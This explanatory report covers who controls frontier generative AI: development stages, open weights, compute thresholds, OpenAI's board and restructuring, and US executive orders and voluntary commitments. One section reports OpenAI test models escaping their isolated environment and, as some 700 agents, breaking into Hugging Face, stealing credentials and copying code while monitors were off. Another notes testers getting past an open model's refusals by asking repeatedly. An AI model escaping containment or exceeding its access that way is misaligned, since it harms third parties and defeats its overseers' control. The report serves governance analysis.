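# Who should control powerful generative AI, and how legislatures have begun to respond

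## What it means to control a generative AI system

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or actions on request. Each product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted using an enormous body of data. People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models of their time frontier models, and the few companies that train them frontier developers. Managers at these companies decide what the models can do, when the public can use them and on what terms. Before 2023, almost no law dealt directly with those decisions. Since then, legislatures, presidents, regulators, courts and military customers have all claimed some control over them.

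The dispute over who should have the final say over generative AI is political. It is also confused, partly because "control" covers several powers that different people hold at different stages of a model's development and use.

### From raw data to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. Research staff decide what to include, and therefore whether the model learns from material such as detailed information on dangerous pathogens. Developers then pre-train the model, running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while it learns general patterns. What it learns is stored in its weights (also known as parameters), the adjustable numbers that determine how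 it turns an input into an output. Because pre-training requires so much money and hardware, senior managers decide whether to start a run and how large to make it. A developer that rents its chips also needs a cloud company willing to supply them.

After pre-training, a model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and rewards the kinds of answers the developer wants, often using human ratings. The developer thereby chooses much of what a user would recognise as the model's character, including which requests it refuses.

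The developer's staff also test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a network, and the developer decides how bad a result has to be before it delays the release or adds safeguards. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents explaining how they manage such risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the practice as still largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes starting to make parts of it mandatory. Even when the results are good, tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterward.

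The developer then builds the model into a system, with a chat window, filters that block some inputs and outputs, web access and other tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5. A company may use a new model internally before or instead of selling it, and outsiders know very little about this internal use.

A developer can release a model as an app, through an API (a connection that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model), or by publishing the weights. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, counts 95 notable models from 2025. API access was the most common route, used for 45 of them, and developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. A business customer using an API decides what product to build and what its own users may do with it, within the developer's terms. The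 developer can monitor the traffic, ban an account, change the model or switch it off.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights ends most of the developer's control over it. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and pass it on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the developer permanently gives up: monitoring, control over who has access, and the ability to withdraw the model. It also lists benefits for users, who can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to unusual tasks, and rely on it without the risk that a supplier will discontinue it.

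A developer can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but this offers little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, the testers overcame the refusals by asking a few more times. Websites that host the model files can take them down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already made.

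How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in hacking skills looks similar or a little wider. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October. An official who blocks a closed model may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by about half a year. This estimate extrapolates from recent gaps, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

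### Six questions

Control over a generative AI system comes apart into six questions, and the answers need not all point to the same institution.

1. **Who owns it?** Owners appoint the managers and take the profits. The company, the weights and the chips may have different owners.
2. **Who may build it?** In most countries, anyone who can pay. The alternative is licensing, a rule that nobody may build or release a model without prior official permission.
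3. **Who may inspect it?** This might be a public authority or an independent evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests the models or audits the developer's safety measures.
4. **Who may stop it?** Stop power is legal authority to delay, block, restrict or withdraw a model.
5. **Who sets the permitted uses?** Developers do so through their terms of service and through training. Laws and large customers can add limits, or press for fewer.
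6. **Who answers for harm?** The candidates are the developer, the business that built a product on the model, and the user. A duty to file incident reports, which notify a public authority of serious harm or a near miss, belongs here too, because nobody can assign blame for an event that nobody reported.

The right to inspect a model, the right to stop it, and the power to decide what it is used for are separate kinds of control. A government that has the right to inspect a model but not to stop it can do little with what it learns. A customer with neither right may still decide what the model is used for through the terms of its contract.

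### How few can build at the frontier

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia produced one, by Stanford HAI's count. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. But "notable" is a loose category that includes many models well short of the frontier.

Computing power is a stricter guide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind could easily have been using more than OpenAI.

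The cost of a single training run is less certain. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which would be about a sixtyfold increase over the same period. The two figures are unlikely to both be right for recent models, and the developers who know the actual costs have stopped publishing the details.

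Developers' total computing budgets give a better idea of the cost of entering the field than the cost of a single training run. Final training runs take a small share of what developers spend on computing for research, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI and two Chinese companies; experiments take far more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

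The developers depend in turn on other companies for hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Each of these six companies has some control over who can build AI systems. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the frontier developers have not cornered the supply.

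### The claimants

Each claimant to these powers has an advantage that the others lack. Company managers know the systems best and can act within hours, and their boards can replace them without waiting for a law. Investors lose money if the company fails, so they have a reason to restrain reckless spending, though perhaps not reckless releases. National governments can compel people to obey and have classified intelligence about attackers that private developers cannot see. American states can act while Congress is deadlocked, and one state's mistake need not bind the others. Courts hear cases from individual people harmed by a product and can make the company pay damages.

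International bodies could assure each country that its rivals accept the same limits. This is the appeal of the nuclear-style inspectorate and treaty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Public ownership would give the profits, and the power to decide what the models are used for, to the people whose writing went into the models and whose jobs the models may change. There is also an argument that no one should control the technology, because it is so powerful that any single controller would be dangerous, and that the safest course is therefore to distribute the model weights widely.

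### The legal instruments

Governments reach a company through a handful of instruments, which differ mostly in how far they bind and how easily someone can undo them.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it covers, courts enforce it, and it stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, but passing one can take years. Statutes often leave the details to an agency, which sets them by administrative rule. A rule has the force of law only within the powers the statute gave the agency, and companies that dislike a rule tend to sue on the grounds that it exceeds those powers.

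An executive order is a US president's instruction to the government's own departments. It can take effect at once, but it cannot give the president powers over private companies beyond those in the constitution and existing statutes, and any later president can cancel it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the rules that single out large models. It lists the European Union's rule, which rests on legislation, as in force, and the American one, which rested on a 2023 executive order, as revoked.

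A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, with no legal penalty specific to that promise if the company breaks it. The White House's current framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk is voluntary in this sense. It covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

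In a procurement contract, the government is a customer, and the terms bind only the two parties. Still, a large enough buyer can ask for terms that no law requires, and a supplier can decline to sell for uses it objects to.

### Compute thresholds

A legislature that wants to regulate frontier developers but not students and start-ups needs a way to tell them apart before a model does any damage. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which legal duties apply. The European Union uses 10<sup>25</sup>, and the American executive order of 2023 used 10<sup>26</sup>.

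*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with one Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> a week. At that rate, performing 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips, and 10<sup>26</sup> would take ten times as many. Real training runs need more chips because they rarely work at their rated speed.

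The argument for counting operations is mostly practical. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage and have more people relying on them. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without learning trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, the duties fall on firms that can afford them. Capability tests are a better measure of danger, but nobody can run them before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

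Epoch AI's estimates for four models show a drawback of the compromise. The score is Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many tests.

| Model | Released | Training operations (estimated) | Score | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
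| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 | No | No |

GPT-4 is weak by present standards but exceeds the European training-compute threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which scores about 22 points higher, falls below it. The scores of the three newer models differ by less than their margins of error, but their estimated training compute differs by a factor of more than 80.

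This is partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another is to shift computing power from training to use, by letting the model work through a problem at length or try many times. None of the thresholds Ansari surveys counts computing power at the time of use. He illustrates the scale of this loophole with a capability that might need 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses more computing power to answer.

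Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computing power used in pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. That reason is weaker now, because *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and computing power at the time of use had both become more important relative to pre-training.

Enforcement is weak as well. Regulators rely on figures that the developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them. Governments could still set up an outside check by cloud companies, one of the main attractions of the idea in 2024, but they have not done so.

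Heim and Koessler intended the compute threshold as an "initial filter" for choosing which models officials should examine, with the results of the examination deciding what the developer must do. The threshold still needs updating. Training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the largest runs go from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> in about seventeen months. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they allow smaller firms to cross it. If a statute fixes the number and gives no agency the power to change it, the legislature has to make every adjustment itself.

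## Who controls OpenAI: board, investors, founders and attorneys general

The public knows more about who controls OpenAI than about who controls any other frontier developer, because a boardroom crisis, a trial and a long negotiation with two state attorneys general put its internal affairs on record. A charity has had the formal power to overrule the company's managers since 2019, but in practice that power has depended on staff, investors and what information reached the charity's directors.

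### The charity and the company beneath it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit corporation in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

By 2019 the organisation wanted far more computing power than donations would pay for, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and reserved any profit above the cap for the non-profit. Microsoft became the largest investor, putting in more than $13 billion from 2019 onward and reportedly claiming about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

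Investors bought a share of the profits but no vote on who ran the company. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, could dismiss its chief executive, and chose its own new members. Its directors owed their legal duty to the mission. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI had also promised that the non-profit would govern AGI technologies, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property excluded them. A majority of a small board could therefore have declined to sell AGI, even though it might be the most valuable product the company ever made.

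### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors gave Microsoft almost no warning and gave the staff no specific example of what Altman had concealed.

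Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that some investors were considering a suit against the board. On Sunday the talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that the company would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

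On Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned, and the number of signatures soon passed 700. Late on Tuesday the directors gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

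The board still had full legal control of OpenAI. But Microsoft had money, chips and rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could credibly offer the staff a way to continue their work elsewhere. Many employees also had a direct financial interest in Altman's return, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of the company but lost nearly all its staff.

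It is hard to tell how much of this the structure caused. The directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had explained themselves. They also won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside inquiry. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and Altman then rejoined the board.

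### The recapitalisation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. The non-profit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science.

Two elected officials stood in the way of OpenAI's recapitalization plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of non-profits incorporated in her state, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. Jennings began a review in October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two offices with prompting OpenAI to change its plan in 2025. They allowed a revised version to proceed in October 2025.

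The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, and the non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

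Not For Private Gain compares the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the non-profit control the company? | Yes, down to its management | No | It appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
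| Who governs AGI? | The non-profit | Not mentioned | The non-profit has no special right |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

The fairness of the non-profit's 26% stake is disputed. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the non-profit with over half the shares. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a financial reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. OpenAI sees the link between money and mission as a strength, since the foundation's resources grow with the company.

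Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, Fortune (2025) reported, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

### What the foundation can still decide

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the foundation's wishes at closing would have taken about 90% of the remaining shares, which was impossible without Microsoft. The foundation's protection weakens if new investors dilute its 26% stake.

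The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells its material assets or issues new shares with the right to vote on directors. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The most important power belongs to the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power comes from a corporate agreement, not a statute.

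The attorneys general kept a supervisory role. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year. The foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. The memorandum contains no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court.

One weakness from the start was that the foundation's directors would be supervising themselves. At closing, all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, though its outcome gives directors little encouragement to try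 again.

The attorneys general required that a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board be appointed within a year. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) from 2017 to 2021, and he has also joined the safety committee. Christiano advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Because of his new post, he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

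### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

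In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. OpenAI relied on time limits that The Free Press Journal gives as three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because the jury found the suit late, it never ruled on whether anyone had betrayed the charity. It did not reach the question about Microsoft either, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

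The verdict therefore shows little about whether the restructuring was lawful. It does show that it is hard to rely on a donor to police a charity that changes gradually, because the donor has to decide early which change is the breach.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The new structure faced its hardest test in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events, largely from OpenAI's disclosures.

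On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed hacking tests three days later. Around 700 agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, later took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

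On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that two employees had warned executives months earlier. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees told the *Times* that no extra security measures followed.

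OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. According to employees cited in the summary, Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, and Altman is not deeply involved.

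*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That is a sensible reason, since a listing would bring in shareholders with no particular attachment to the mission. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and those investors will want a return too.

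### A trust and two founders

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that entitles it to elect a majority of the board. This avoids the overlap at OpenAI, where most directors answer to both the charity and the business. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trustees would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 if the staff sided with a dismissed chief executive.

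One person controls Meta and another controls xAI. Mark Zuckerberg owns a small minority of Meta's shares, but his carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes. Elon Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026. Neither has to worry about his board removing him. A founder in this position could hold back a profitable model for years despite investors' objections, but nobody inside the company could make him do so.

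### How well control from inside has worked

The case for these structures is stronger than the events of 2023 suggest. Directors have an insider's speed and knowledge, and they can use their powers quietly. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns from its own researchers, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This kind of oversight is trusted widely enough to be included in the White House accord that six companies signed that month.

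Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee has used its power on real products, though the public still does not know which models it delayed or why. The decision on Astra is weaker evidence, because researchers raised the concerns and management may have acted on its own.

The Hugging Face attack counts against the structure, although the committee had the formal powers it needed. Its authority covers how OpenAI develops and releases models, so it could have demanded better safeguards during testing. But the committee can only act on what it knows, and the public doesn't know whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. The two employees' warnings went to executives who had a release date to meet.

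The committee also depends on standards the company writes. OpenAI was supposed to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, before any model reached the "critical" level of capability. Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for hacking without updating the framework.

A few low-cost changes would help, such as giving the committee its own staff and letting employees report to it directly. But staff and investors would still have the leverage they showed in 2023, and with OpenAI valued at $1.4 trillion, both have far more to lose from a fight. Bonta and Jennings do not depend on either group, but they had the most bargaining power when OpenAI wanted their approval for the restructuring, which they have now given. To stop a dangerous test that the committee had allowed, they would probably have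 to persuade a judge first.

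## Washington without a statute: hearings, presidential orders and company promises

Six months before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require companies like his to apply for a federal licence. Congress never passed such a requirement. Two presidents have relied instead on executive orders and company promises. The exception was a period of eighteen days in June 2026, when officials used an existing law to block public access to two models.

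### The licence Altman proposed

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as its senior Republican. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. The power to stop a company's work by revoking its licence would have given the government more authority over Altman's company than Congress has given it since.

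The other two witnesses disagreed about whether to create such an agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, also wanted one. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Under her approach, a hospital might face rules about AI diagnosis, but nobody would need permission to train the model behind it.

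In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. People harmed by AI could sue, and AI companies could not claim the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post.

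Opponents replied that licences protect the companies that already have them. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more on a newcomer than on Google. A young agency would also need to borrow expertise from the companies it licensed, and might write their existing practices into its standards, a form of regulatory capture. Open-weight developers had a separate worry, since they could hardly satisfy an agency that expected to be able to withdraw a model.

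Altman partly answered this concern by telling the senators that the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects. A capability threshold would spare start-ups that never get near the frontier, but not a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. Legal fees, though, would add little to what such a company already has to spend on training. The more serious danger is that an agency with the power to refuse a licence on vague grounds can hold back a challenger for months, and incumbents know how to lobby for that.

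Neither chamber ever voted on the framework. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left safety rules to the Senate's committees. By then an election was six months away, and House Republican leaders had little interest in creating a new regulator. The Trump administration that took office in January 2025 wanted fewer AI rules, and that December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The industry had also become less enthusiastic. Altman told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

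### Eight promises

While the senators were drafting, the White House asked the companies for promises. On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities before release, using outsiders as well as their own staff;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
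- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study social risks such as bias;
- work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, for a total of sixteen.

The promises covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the companies said they would honor them until regulation on the same issues took effect. The Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for deceiving consumers, which gives some public promises indirect legal force. But wording such as "invest in cybersecurity" is so vague that a breach would be very hard to prove.

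In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

The scores measure how much an outsider could confirm two years on, which for the security of the weights was almost nothing. A company with excellent security that sensibly kept the details to itself would get no credit, so a zero does not prove that its weights were unguarded. The lack of evidence is still a serious gap, because a thief who copies a closed model's weights ends the developer's control over it as thoroughly as publication would.

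### Executive Order 14110

Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a sufficiently large model. The company had to disclose its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected the training process and the weights from attackers, and how the model performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or find and exploit software flaws.

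Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could theoretically perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 320,000 A100 chips and, at full speed, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. Training GPT-4 had taken roughly a fifth of that number, so Biden's officials had set the threshold above the best-known model of the day to hear about its successors early.

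Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes the act as giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Later administrations used it to survey industries that supply the military. Opponents thought applying it to commercial software was a stretch. But the reporting section gave Commerce no power to delay or block a model, and asking companies for information is much closer to those surveys than forbidding them to release a product would have been.

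In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have put the reports on a quarterly schedule, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back, ending the first federal duty on frontier developers after less than fifteen months.

A more modest arrangement outlived it. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the test results or cover every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. They probably survived because officials learned about new models before release and the companies got testers with access to government expertise on weapons and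 hacking.

### The order of June 2026

Trump's own order followed alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley over Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

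Trump planned to sign a voluntary version on 21 May but called off the signing that day. He said he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* attributes the cancellation to calls from technology leaders, including David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version allowed 30.

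Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review would work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, develops classified tests of hacking ability with other agencies. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
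2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days run until trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe them as a review before the later public release. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer could offer a single day. It also has no procedure if officials find something alarming, and it expressly rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence or permit.

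Trump's trigger is better than the one in Biden's 2023 order, which counted training operations, a poor guide to what a model can do. The NSA's tests measure hacking ability directly, but they don't cover other dangers. Biden's reports also covered biological weapons, whereas a model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside Trump's scheme.

### A framework that few people have read

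The order left most of the practical details to a framework, due within 60 days. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went through it with a group of companies and told them the public would not see it.

The known details of the framework come from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who accesses them. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, so no single office is responsible for it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes the tests more realistic but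 leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a follow-up published on 9 September, reported that the companies at the August meeting could not photograph or scan the document and were largely working from memory. One source summed up the document's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final copy had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during testing that summer.

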